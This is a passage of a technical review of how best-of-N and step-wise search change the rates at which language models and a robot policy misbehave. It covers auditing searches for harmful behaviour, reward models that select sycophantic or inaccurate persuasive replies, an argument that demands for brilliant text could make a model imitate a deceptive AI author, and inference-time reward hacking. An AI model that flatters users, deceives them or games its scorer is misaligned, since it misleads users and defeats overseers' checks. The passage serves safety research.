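Gemma-4-E4B barely mentioned goblins. Skapars and Manino suggest it may be harder to steer, and they used a β of 1 or less for six of its eight behaviours, compared with 1.5 to 4 for Qwen3.5-4B. Its low scores on some harmful behaviours may reflect this more than better safety training.

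Mixing also raises token probabilities regardless of the behaviour, because multiplying two similar distributions favours tokens that were already likely in both, much as a low temperature does. When Skapars and Manino raised the temperature to offset this in the self-harm test, the average token probability fell from 54.4% to 51.6%, about the same as for ordinary output. The judge score was still 97.6%.

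### The rate without the search

The most direct test is to switch the search off and see how often the behaviour occurs. Skapars and Manino did something close to this for three behaviours in two models. They gave the ordinary model the same messages and counted how many replies it needed for the best to score as high, on average, as a single reply from the mixture. This took between 11 and 898 replies, with a median of 48.5.

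Plain sampling can therefore reach the same scores. This answers part of the objection, because the model can produce all of these behaviours at its ordinary settings. But the search scores are a poor guide to how rare each behaviour is. Mixing raised Qwen3.5-4B's score by 48 points for political bias and 44 for encouraging self-harm, yet plain sampling needed 63 replies to match the first score and 898 to match the second.

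Mixing didn't produce the high-scoring replies that came from plain sampling, and it didn't make them any more probable than the model's other replies. The search may therefore find a different version of the misbehaviour from the one users would meet. A developer who trains the model on the search's examples could then leave the more common version in place.

A related method shows how large the gap between the two rates can be. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compares a model's token scores before and after a stage of training and exaggerates the difference. In one test, Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the trained model gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws, and the exaggerated version did so once in 30. Goodfire recommends the method for detecting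 behaviours but warns that it would overestimate their frequency.

Another of Goodfire's tests found a behaviour before it could be measured in the model itself. When OLMo 2 1B was 5% of the way through a training stage, it refused in all 50,000 draws to say something harmful on request. The exaggerated version complied once in 25 draws. By the end of the stage, the model itself complied once in 100 draws. The search result was a useful warning about where the training was heading, but not a fair description of the model at that point.

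When a harmful response depends on an unlikely opening, an auditor can often work out a minimum rate for the behaviour with little computation. In the earlier example, the first token had a probability of 1 in 10,000. The auditor could fix that token, sample many continuations normally, and count the harmful ones. If 80% are harmful, the behaviour rate is at least 8 in 100,000. The probability of the one exact text would give a minimum of only about 2.5 in 10¹⁴. Other openings may lead to the same behaviour, so the true rate could be higher.

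The research lab Transluce has proposed a general lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet a stated criterion, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* says the bound relies on samples from a separate proposal model. A lower bound can show that a behaviour is common enough to worry about, but not that it is rare. For that, an auditor needs to estimate the rate itself, for example with importance sampling, which corrects for sampling from a different distribution.

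All of these rates are for prompts the auditor chose. The full version of BLOOM-WILT searches over the user's messages as well as the model's replies, so even a high rate may depend on a conversation that few people would have. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* by searching for whole categories of user requests that lead a model to misbehave, instead of single prompts that real users are unlikely to write.

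## Sycophancy and deception when search follows a score

An auditor's search rewards misbehaviour, but a product's scorer usually rewards something the developer wants, such as human approval. Such a scorer makes sycophancy more common only where responses that agree with the user's mistake tend to rank near the top. Shapira and colleagues, who proved the formula for best-of-N, also measured how often agreement gets the higher score.

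### When agreement outscores correction

Shapira and colleagues took their test questions from SycophancyEval, in which a user leans towards a wrong answer. In one version, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In the other, the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with a hidden instruction to agree and 64 with a hidden instruction to correct the mistake. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all 128.

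Agreeing responses had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

The next experiment used no hidden instruction and ran best-of-N on a different model, a version of Llama 3 that had been trained on example conversations but hadn't yet gone through RLHF. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fell with N on the others. The paper plots these rates without giving the numbers, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

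An average over all prompts could hide this split. Suppose a model agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time on every prompt. If selection raises that rate to 60% on 35% of prompts and lowers it to 2% on the rest, the overall rate rises only to about 22%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that the scorer has almost no effect, even though sycophancy has tripled on about a third of the prompts.

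The result partly follows from the design, because the same reward model sorted the prompts into two groups and chose the responses. The prediction could still have failed, because the sorting used responses that another model had been instructed to write, and those might have been a poor guide to how ordinary responses would rank.

The main weakness of the 30–40% figure is also that the model was told to agree. This probably made its answers warmer as well, and reward models may give higher scores to warmth. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't control for length or sentiment. At least one of their prompts, in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, contains no mistake.

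The figure is also a share of prompts, so it is a poor guide to how often users would receive a sycophantic response. If a model almost never produces a response that agrees with a particular false claim, even a badly biased scorer will have almost no such responses to select.

### How raters' preferences reach the scorer

To train a reward model, developers show people two responses to the same message and ask which is better. Training then finds scores that predict these choices. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people choose response A over response B depends only on the difference in their scores:

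P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If raters choose an agreeing response over a correction 60% of the time, the agreeing response scores about 0.41 higher. This gap is modest, but best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Suppose the model agrees with the user's mistake in 10% of draws, and every agreeing response scores 0.41 above every correction. Best-of-20 then returns an agreeing response 88% of the time.

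Real scores also depend on many other qualities, which weakens the effect. To estimate how much each quality matters, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features. People had already compared the responses in each pair for helpfulness, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to those choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also helped.

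A preference of 56% to 44% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.24. If differences in other qualities make the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-100 makes a rare agreeing response only about 1.8 times as common, far below the maximum of 100 times. A small bias therefore matters most when the candidates are otherwise nearly identical.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because an agreeing response can feel more supportive, even to someone who doesn't share the user's belief. Alternatively, the rater may hold the same mistaken belief. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the responses, but they haven't tested this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) places sycophancy, along with length and formatting, among the surface features that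 remain when training reduces a complicated human judgement to one number.

Averages become less informative as N grows, but the average score gap can mislead even when N is 2. Suppose raters choose 90% of the agreeing responses over a correction 60% of the time each, but the other 10% are so crude that raters choose them only 1% of the time. The crude ones score about 4.6 below the corrections, which pulls the average for agreement slightly below the average for correction. The prompt would then count as one where correction scores higher. Yet 90% of the agreeing responses outrank every correction, so best-of-N would make agreement more common at any N above 1.

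Sycophancy also has sources other than the scorer. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, which points to earlier stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares preference data with the example conversations used in one of those stages. The earlier stages help set how often a model is sycophantic under plain sampling.

### Earlier experiments with best-of-N

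In 2023, Sharma and colleagues drew 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They ranked the responses with the reward model used to train Claude 2 and measured three kinds of sycophancy. In feedback sycophancy, the model judges a text more favourably when the user likes it. In answer sycophancy, its factual answers shift towards the user's belief. In mimicry, it repeats the user's mistake, for example by analysing a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's.

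When the reward model picked the best of N responses, answer sycophancy and mimicry fell as N rose to 32, while feedback sycophancy rose. Selection by one scorer can thus suppress one kind of sycophancy and amplify another. Mimicry increased, however, when Claude 2 was trained with reinforcement learning against the same reward model, so the best-of-N result didn't predict the effect of training. This comparison is loose because the starting models and prompts may have differed.

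The correction was simply to insert, before scoring a conversation, an exchange in which the user asks for truthful responses and the assistant agrees. With the same reward model, responses chosen with this addition were consistently less sycophantic than those chosen without it.

In a second experiment with far more draws, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and sampled 4,096 responses to each from the helpful-only model, which they told to agree convincingly. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model ranked a sycophantic response first in about 75% of cases. A hypothetical scorer that ranks a truthful response first whenever there is one would have returned a sycophantic response in about 25%.

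The perfect scorer fails only when all 4,096 responses are sycophantic. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the model had written at least one truthful response, but the reward model ranked a sycophantic one above it. More draws wouldn't necessarily have helped in those cases, because a truthful response was already available. Averaged over all the misconceptions, selection by the reward model still reduced sycophancy from the high level that the instruction to agree had produced.

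How much search favors sycophancy depends heavily on which truthful responses are available. Claude 2's reward model scored convincing agreement with a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually did better than agreement, although on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. A related reward model had picked each agreeing response as the best of 4,096, so these figures apply to unusually persuasive agreement. Human raters who couldn't look anything up also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

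Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested the feedback that a public model, OpenChat-3.5, gives on poems. The user says they like the poem, says they dislike it, or gives no opinion, and GPT-4 judges which feedback is more positive. The measure is the share of poems that get more positive feedback when the user says they like them, minus the share that do when the user says they dislike them. It is near zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion and 100 points for one that always follows it.

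With a reward model called UltraRM as the scorer, the gap grew as N rose to 32. Papadatos and Freedman then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity, on about 400 examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses. They subtracted a multiple of the probe's output from the original score:

corrected score = reward − λ × sycophancy score

The researchers set λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much between responses as the reward did. With the corrected score, the gap shrank as N grew. The probe's training data included similar feedback on other poems, so poems were a fairly easy test. The paper does not establish how much the penalty lowers the quality of the feedback.

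With a smaller reward model, Starling-RM, best-of-N reduced sycophancy even without a correction.

| Scorer | Kind of sycophancy | Change as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2's reward model | Feedback on arguments | Rises |
| Claude 2's reward model | Answers to factual questions | Falls |
| Claude 2's reward model | Repeating the user's mistake | Falls |
| UltraRM | Feedback on poems | Rises |
| UltraRM with penalty | Feedback on poems | Falls |
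| Starling-RM | Feedback on poems | Falls |
| Starling-RM with penalty | Feedback on poems | Falls faster |

Papadatos and Freedman offer two explanations for the result with Starling-RM. It learned only from comparisons made by AI, so it may not have picked up the human bias, or it may have been too small to learn it. The second explanation looks weaker now, since Shapira and colleagues found about the same bias in a reward model less than a tenth the size. Their reward models all learned from human comparisons, so their results don't test the first explanation. However, the AI that made Starling-RM's comparisons was itself somewhat sycophantic, which weakens that explanation.

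These experiments cover a narrow range of behaviour, mostly factual mistakes and feedback on short texts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes newer benchmarks for other forms of sycophancy, such as excessively validating how users would like to see themselves. The results for Claude 2's reward model give reason not to assume that those forms would move in the same direction.

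### Selecting for persuasiveness

The best evidence on selection and false statements comes from a study of political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation.

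In some conditions, a reward model selected the replies that participants saw. Hackenburg and colleagues had trained a version of GPT-4o on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in a later study), and the participant received the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-N applied at every turn, and it doesn't change the persuading model's weights, though the paper classes it as "post-training".

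The clearest results come from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, that the researchers had trained for ordinary conversation. Selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Another model with access to web search judged the accuracy, and its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84).

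Roughly 30% of the 8-billion-parameter model's claims were inaccurate, so a rise of 2.2 percentage points is a small amplification, by a factor of about 1.07. But selection also added 1.15 claims per conversation. If a conversation had 5.6 claims before selection, the average over the whole study, the number of inaccurate claims would rise from about 1.7 to 2.2, an increase of nearly 30%.

Selection increased persuasion less for commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, by an average of 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the scorer has less variation to select from. This fits the low branching factors that Yang and colleagues measured in models trained to be helpful and safe. A product could get around this limit by giving each candidate a different instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that this would work better,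 but they compared only replies written under the same instruction.

The study mostly supports the view that selection favoured false claims because they appeared in replies that were persuasive for another reason. Replies packed with facts and evidence were the most persuasive, whether or not the facts were right. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones made replies more persuasive. A scorer that predicts persuasion would then favour replies with many claims, and a model that has to produce more facts may get more of them wrong.

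They also tested this directly by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than a model told to use facts and evidence, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

The link between persuasion and inaccuracy isn't inevitable. Fine-tuning the same Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate, with no clear gain in persuasion.

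### False statements and intent to deceive

A fact-check can show that a claim is inaccurate, but not that it is deceptive, because it can't establish whether the model had the correct information. The models in the persuasion study were instructed to persuade, and false claims could serve that goal. It is unknown whether they had the facts right and misstated them or had the facts wrong.

One way to test whether ignorance explains the false claims would be to ask the same model about each one in a fresh conversation, with no one to persuade. If the model then rejects the claim, ignorance is a poor explanation. The misconceptions experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to this test, since they sorted the misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. But a different model, a version of Claude 1.3, defended the misconceptions because its instructions required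 it.

In ordinary best-of-N, the scorer acts after the model has written every candidate, so selection can't give the model an aim it lacked when writing. It can still return misleading responses more often, and these mislead the user whether or not the model had that aim. The effect on the model's aims is less clear when the scorer selects a reply at every turn, because each chosen reply becomes part of the conversation the model continues. If the scorer picks a reply containing a false claim, the model may then defend that claim.

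If selection favours honest errors, checking facts before ranking the candidates should remove most of the problem. Text written to mislead is harder to catch because it can consist entirely of true statements chosen to leave a false impression.

### Demanding better text than people write

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical argument that searching for very good text could favour deception, even if the scorer has no bias towards falsehood. The argument concerns a language model that purely predicts text. Given the start of a document, such a model produces the most plausible continuation, which depends on who is likely to have written the document.

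Their illustration is chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was almost certainly the work of exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. In the same way, asking a predictor for a brilliant research paper may lead it to imitate an AI author, and some of the AI authors it can imagine are deceptive. The argument needs four premises:

1. The model works as a predictor, so its text depends on who it infers the author to be.
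2. It gives some probability to the existence of capable AI systems that would write in order to manipulate their readers.
3. The demanded text is less likely to come from a person than from such a system.
4. The model can imitate that system well enough for the imitation to be dangerous.

The model only has to represent the possibility that such a system exists, as a human novelist can, so the training data doesn't need to contain any text by one.

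As an invented example, suppose that when asked for an ordinary research paper, the model writes a brilliant and manipulative one in one draw in a million, and a brilliant and honest one in one draw in ten million. Then ten of every eleven brilliant papers, or about 91%, are manipulative. The same arithmetic applies to the hard programming task, where most of the programs that passed the tests were cheats.

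Hubinger and colleagues focus mainly on prompts, and search is considerably safer than prompting in this case. A prompt that makes the model treat the paper as brilliant could raise the manipulative share to 91% in a single draw. Best-of-100 with the ordinary prompt can raise it to at most one in 10,000, because best-of-N can multiply an output's probability by at most N. A product could reach 91% by drawing until a brilliant paper appeared, but this would take about 900,000 draws on average. Search that selects at every step could reach 91% with much less text.

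Hubinger and colleagues point out that if each draw has a probability p of imitating a deceptive system, one can make only about 1/p draws before expecting to meet one. This limits exposure, which is the right measure for them because they assume that merely reading such text could be disastrous. The limit also assumes that the draws are independent. If the model is certain about whether deceptive systems exist, either all the draws imitate one or none do, so more draws add no risk.

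They are more worried about feeding one output into the next prompt, as a system might do to get years of research out of a model. A large body of brilliant work that appears overnight is even less plausible as human work than a single brilliant paper, so each round makes a deceptive author a relatively better explanation. Their most cautious remedy is to ask for less, by raising the requested quality gradually and stopping when the results stop improving, since asking for more after that adds risk without benefit.

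Each premise is open to objection, and Hubinger and colleagues raise several objections themselves. An implausible document has other possible explanations. A predictor might treat it as fiction, a joke, or a prompt someone has given it, and continue it accordingly. It might also infer that human research is further along, which would make brilliant human work unsurprising.

The first premise is doubtful for today's chatbots, which have had much training beyond prediction. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible that many such models still behave like predictors, but they don't establish it. The third premise depends on the balance between honest and deceptive authors. As AI systems write more good work, excellence becomes stronger evidence that the author is an AI, but not necessarily a deceptive one if most of that work is honest. In the example, if honest AI systems raised the rate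 of brilliant honest papers to one in 100,000, the manipulative share would fall from 91% to 9%.

The paper's only tests are a few informal trials with GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model from OpenAI. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model sidestepped this extreme demand by writing that no single solution exists. When the title also presented the document as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution, so the supposed author did affect what it wrote.

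In another trial, GPT-3.5 ended an article on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". When the authorship question came at the start of the article, it named "Sophia" instead. This fits the idea that the model inferred an AI author from the text, although Hubinger and colleagues note that its training as an assistant may have biased it towards that answer. None of the trials involved deception or used a scorer.

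There is therefore very little direct evidence on deception. The persuasion study measured false claims under selection but did not test whether the models knew the claims were false. BLOOM-WILT found high scores for strategic deception, but its search rewarded deception directly. Nobody appears to have measured how often a product's users would receive knowingly deceptive text as N grows under an ordinary scorer. Such an experiment would need tasks where a separate test can establish what the model knows, and enough plain samples to measure the starting rate. To test the argument about brilliant text, it would also have to vary the quality demanded while keeping N fixed.

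## When the scorer penalises harm

A developer can build the scorer to rank harmful responses last. If it always does so, a harmful response reaches the user only when every candidate is harmful. A model that responds harmfully to some request in 20% of draws would then do so about once in 390,000 times with best-of-8. Even a 50% rate would fall to 0.4%. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model, or know in advance how often it misbehaves or on which prompts, but these reductions depend on the scorer ranking harmful responses last every time.

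### Ranking down the base model's habits

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tried this kind of selection on student models trained to reason about safety before they answer. A stronger teacher model reads a safety policy and writes out its reasoning and response to many requests, and the smaller student learns to reproduce both without seeing the policy. The experiments combined seven teachers with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

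The students still gave unsafe responses, but for many of the requests where a single sampled response was unsafe, more than half of eight samples were safe. Pathmanathan and Huang noticed that after an unsafe response, the student's internal state tended to resemble that of the base model, the same model before safety training. Their scorer therefore runs each of eight responses through both models, compares their internal states at the twelfth layer, and picks the response for which those states differ most.

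The table gives average changes relative to a single draw. The first three columns show how often harmful prompts from three collections got an unsafe response. The last two show performance on school mathematics (GSM8K) and exam questions (MMLU).

| Best-of-8, ranked by | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar internal state | −28% | −31% | −35% | −8% | −11% |
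| Least similar token probabilities | −19% | −17% | −32% | −30% | −36% |
| Lowest perplexity | +26% | +32% | +8% | +5% | +2% |
| Highest self-certainty | +46% | +76% | +87% | +6% | −6% |

Comparing internal states gives amplification factors of roughly 0.65 to 0.72, a real improvement, but a perfect scorer should do far better because so many batches contained a safe response. Choosing the best layer separately for each model and collection would have cut unsafe responses by 42% to 56%, but a developer would have to know the results first. An 11% drop in performance on exam questions seems large for a general-purpose assistant, although Pathmanathan and Huang call the loss in usefulness minimal.

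Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model, and self-certainty measures how concentrated the model's token probabilities are. Selecting for confidence by either measure made the models better at mathematics but less safe, so a developer who chose a scorer by its mathematics results could easily pick one that increases harm. The result is also direct evidence that favouring likely responses can amplify harm. However, perplexity averages over tokens, so a short refusal loses the advantage it would have in a search for the most probable complete response.

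Comparing internal states still produced reductions of 22% to 48% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. But the scorer barely helped models that had only ordinary instruction training, where the change was at most 2.3%. It also did little against a program that keeps rewriting the prompt until an attack works. That program's success rate fell from 68% to 66% on one model and stayed at 18% on another.

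### Random and systematic errors

With an imperfect scorer, the true quality of returned responses can fall as N grows, even while their scores keep rising. Khalaf and colleagues call this inference-time reward hacking. The hacking threshold is the setting at which true quality peaks. They compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, a response can win because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and the largest overestimate tends to grow with the size of the batch.

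Random error alone doesn't turn suppression into amplification, though. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful and the scorer rates safe ones one point higher on average, with random errors that follow the same bell curve for both kinds (a standard deviation of one point). Best-of-2 then returns a harmful response 5.3% of the time and best-of-100 0.6% of the time. With a perfect scorer, the rates would be 1% and practically zero, so the errors weaken suppression considerably, but the rate still falls with every extra draw. It would rise again only if harmful responses were over-represented among the very highest scores, as polished flattery was in the earlier example. A scorer's average error rate doesn't show whether this is the case.

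Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any bounded measure of quality, true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. This is too general, because the behaviour described earlier whose rate rises, falls and rises again is a counterexample. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once between the bottom of the ranking and the top. This condition matters in practice because their procedure for finding the hacking threshold relies on a single peak.

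### A robot with a faulty simulator

The most detailed measurements of safety under an imperfect scorer come from robotics. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, used a model called π0.5, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements for a robot arm. The whole study took place in simulation. It covered 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, 60 cases in all, such as putting an apple on a plate or handing over a can of soda. Safety rules restricted how the robot could grasp objects and required it to avoid obstacles and simulated human hands. The robot attempted each case ten times at every setting, choosing its movements as follows:

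1. The model proposes N short sequences of movements, with N between 1 and 75.
2. A verifier, which is a separate run of the physics simulator, predicts the effect of each sequence over the next five control steps.
3. Each sequence gets a score, half for safety and half for progress on the task.
4. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest score, and the cycle starts again.

Khattar and colleagues then introduced errors into the verifier only. In one version, the predicted positions of objects had a random error of about 10 centimetres in each direction. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table shows the share of attempts that broke at least one safety rule.

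| Cases | Verifier | N | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | Perfect | 1 → 75 | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 | Imperfect (average of three) | 1 → 75 | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Human safety, hardest level | Arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 10% → 18% |
| Obstacle avoidance, easiest level | Arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 4% → 16% |
| Placing a banana | Arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 40% → 80% |

Across all cases, search with a perfect verifier cut violations by more than half, while search with imperfect verifiers cut them by only about an eighth. Some violations remained even with the perfect verifier, partly because it evaluated only five steps ahead and could accept a violation in exchange for progress.

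Khattar and colleagues picked the groups and tasks behind the three rises after seeing the results, so the rises show that more search can increase violations but not how often it does. They also rest on few attempts. In the human-safety group, violations rose from five attempts out of 50 to nine (18%), and the banana task had only ten attempts per setting. With 18 attempts per case, violations in the human-safety group still rose, from 13% to 20%.

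The human-safety result isn't reward hacking by the definition above, because the average predicted score also fell between N = 30 and N = 75. A frying-pan task fits the definition better. As N grew from 5 to 75, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their score in the correct simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot would have hurt no one, because it broke no rules and only failed at the task.

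An unsafe movement can win because the verifier predicts the violation but gives the movement enough credit for progress to outweigh the penalty, or because the verifier misses the violation. As N grows, the candidates nearly always include one that the verifier predicts to be safe, so movements with predicted violations tend to lose. The unsafe movements that still win are increasingly those whose violations it misses.

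Whether these misses also become more frequent depends on how much progress the missed movements make. Suppose 10% of candidates are unsafe and the verifier misses one in twenty of them, so that 0.5% of all candidates are unsafe but look safe. If these make no more progress than other candidates, about 0.55% of the chosen movements will be unsafe, however large N becomes. If they always make the most progress, perhaps because the shortest route passes too close to a hand, 31% of the chosen movements will be unsafe at N = 75.

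To count missed violations, Khattar and colleagues applied a stricter rule to saved decisions from runs with misplaced objects. The rule discards every candidate with a predicted violation and picks the remaining one that makes the most progress. The number of decisions where it picked an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of the rise may come from decisions that the 5-candidate count leaves out. With 5 candidates, the rule discarded every option at 268 decisions, while with 75 at least one candidate always remained. If a quarter of the picks at those 268 decisions were unsafe, they would account for the whole increase.

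The evidence from the other two errors doesn't have this problem. There, missed violations rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong arm, over nearly the same number of decisions at each N. A rule that uses only the verifier's predictions can't filter these out, because the verifier predicts no violation for them.

All of this concerns robot movements and may not carry over to conversation. The researchers put the errors into the verifier by hand, whereas the errors of a harmful-text classifier depend on wording and topic. In many robot tasks, speed also conflicts directly with safety. A similar conflict arises when a scorer rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness, since a response that complies with a dangerous request may look very helpful. But nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on chatbots, with scorer errors of known size and N varied over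 a wide range.

### Hedging against the scorer

One remedy is to rely less on the top score. Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and then picks one at random, with probabilities that favour high scores:

chance of picking a candidate ∝ e^(λ × its score)

This method is the same as plain sampling when λ is zero and approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ grows. Khalaf and colleagues tested it with scores that were correct for 95% of responses and reversed for the top 5%. With a well-chosen λ and around 50 or more candidates, true quality was about 10% higher than under best-of-N.

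On the robot tasks, with 75 candidates, soft selection reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% when the arm was too weak, from 9.5% to 7.2% when it was too strong, and from 9.8% to 8.2% when objects were misplaced. Khattar and colleagues tried four strengths of selection on the same cases, and each of these results used a different one. A developer who had to choose one strength in advance would probably gain less.

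Soft selection also provides less protection than ordinary best-of-N when the scorer is good. Suppose 10% of candidates are harmful and the scorer rates all of them two points below the rest. With λ at 1, each harmful candidate is 14% as likely to be picked as a safe one, so for large N about 1.5% of returned outputs are harmful, compared with almost none under ordinary best-of-N.

Choosing λ or N well requires a sample of responses whose true quality is known. Khalaf and colleagues suggest having a better but slower judge score such a sample once. That is reasonable for average quality, but the sample will probably contain no examples of a very rare harm.

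Another remedy lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable on text unlike what it learned from. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. Its predictions are worse for unusual responses, so the prediction error serves as a penalty:

cautious score = reward − λ × prediction error

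They tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 candidates per question. The table shows accuracy at 512 candidates:

| Ranked by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. The penalty prevented this decline and raised accuracy slightly above the peak. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K questions, and on the two harder collections, working without the reward model was better than correcting it. Some of the penalty's gain may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 had a wrong answer in the wrong format, and it fell to 996th once the penalty was applied.

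Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety, but they tested it only on reasoning. It should suppress harmful responses that look strange. It would do much less about fluent, conventional harmful responses, which a model may produce rarely even though their style is ordinary. The penalty could also count against refusals if the typical responses used for training contained few of them.

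Khattar and colleagues also tried fitting the weights of safety and progress in the score to saved decisions for which they had the correct scores. The new weights worked well in the human-safety group with the overly strong arm, where violations at N = 75 occurred in 2 of 50 attempts, compared with 6 of 50 for soft selection with the old weights. Across the 57 cases not used for fitting, violations with that arm fell only from 5.4% to 4.4%. With the weak arm they rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. With misplaced objects they rose from 8.5% to 9.2%, even though the fitting had used the same cases. In that version, the fitted weight for safety was zero, apparently because the predicted violations were so unreliable that ignoring them gave the best average score.

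### Errors in scoring unfinished responses

Selection at every step can multiply a behaviour's rate by up to N^T instead of N, and it can suppress behaviours just as strongly. But it needs a scorer that can score unfinished text, usually called a process verifier or process reward model, and the scorer's errors build up.

The quality of this scorer can determine whether search helps. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran the same beam search over reasoning steps with two scorers, a trained process reward model and perplexity, on 5,975 questions from mathematics, science, medicine and logic. With four partial responses in the beam, the reward model raised the accuracy of three models by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Ranking by perplexity left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of the other two by 5.4 and 3.9 points.

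Dalal and colleagues also derive a limit on how many candidates are useful at each step:

largest useful number = 1 + e^(Δ² / 2σ²)

Here Δ is the average score advantage of a correct candidate over a wrong one, and σ is the size of the random error. If the advantage equals the error, the limit is between two and three candidates. At twice the error it is about 8, and at three times about 91. The limit is roughly where the best of many wrong candidates starts to outscore a single correct one. Beyond it, search still does better than a random pick under the same assumptions, because the correct candidate is more likely to be chosen than any other single candidate. The losses with perplexity therefore probably reflect a systematic preference for predictable text as well as random error.

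Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse multi-step search, calling a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the right answer. A search that never goes back succeeds only if it keeps at least one viable partial solution at every step. If the risk of losing the last one is 2% at each step, the search has a 45% chance of failing over 30 steps. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but it also adds dead ends that might score too highly.

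A wider beam should help, but less than its width suggests. A beam with four places loses every viable partial solution only if at least four dead ends outscore all of them. However, a scorer tends to make similar errors on similar texts, so if it overrates one dead end, it will probably overrate variations on it too, and these can fill the beam. *SPLICE* (2026), a paper on searching over prompts, calls a beam collapsed when every two members share an ancestor other than the starting point.

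If a safety scorer overrates one harmful opening, the search may collapse onto it. Every surviving response then begins with that opening, and a final check on the finished responses has no safe one to select. If the search collapses onto a refusal instead, the result is safer, but the system may also refuse harmless requests.

Joo and Klabjan address this problem by keeping partial solutions that score well but differ from one another. This improved search with a process reward model by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 mathematical settings. *PRM-BAS* (2025) instead starts with a wide beam and narrows it, because its process reward model was least accurate at the early steps, when there was little text to score. Refusals may be easier to recognise early, since they are usually evident from the first few words.

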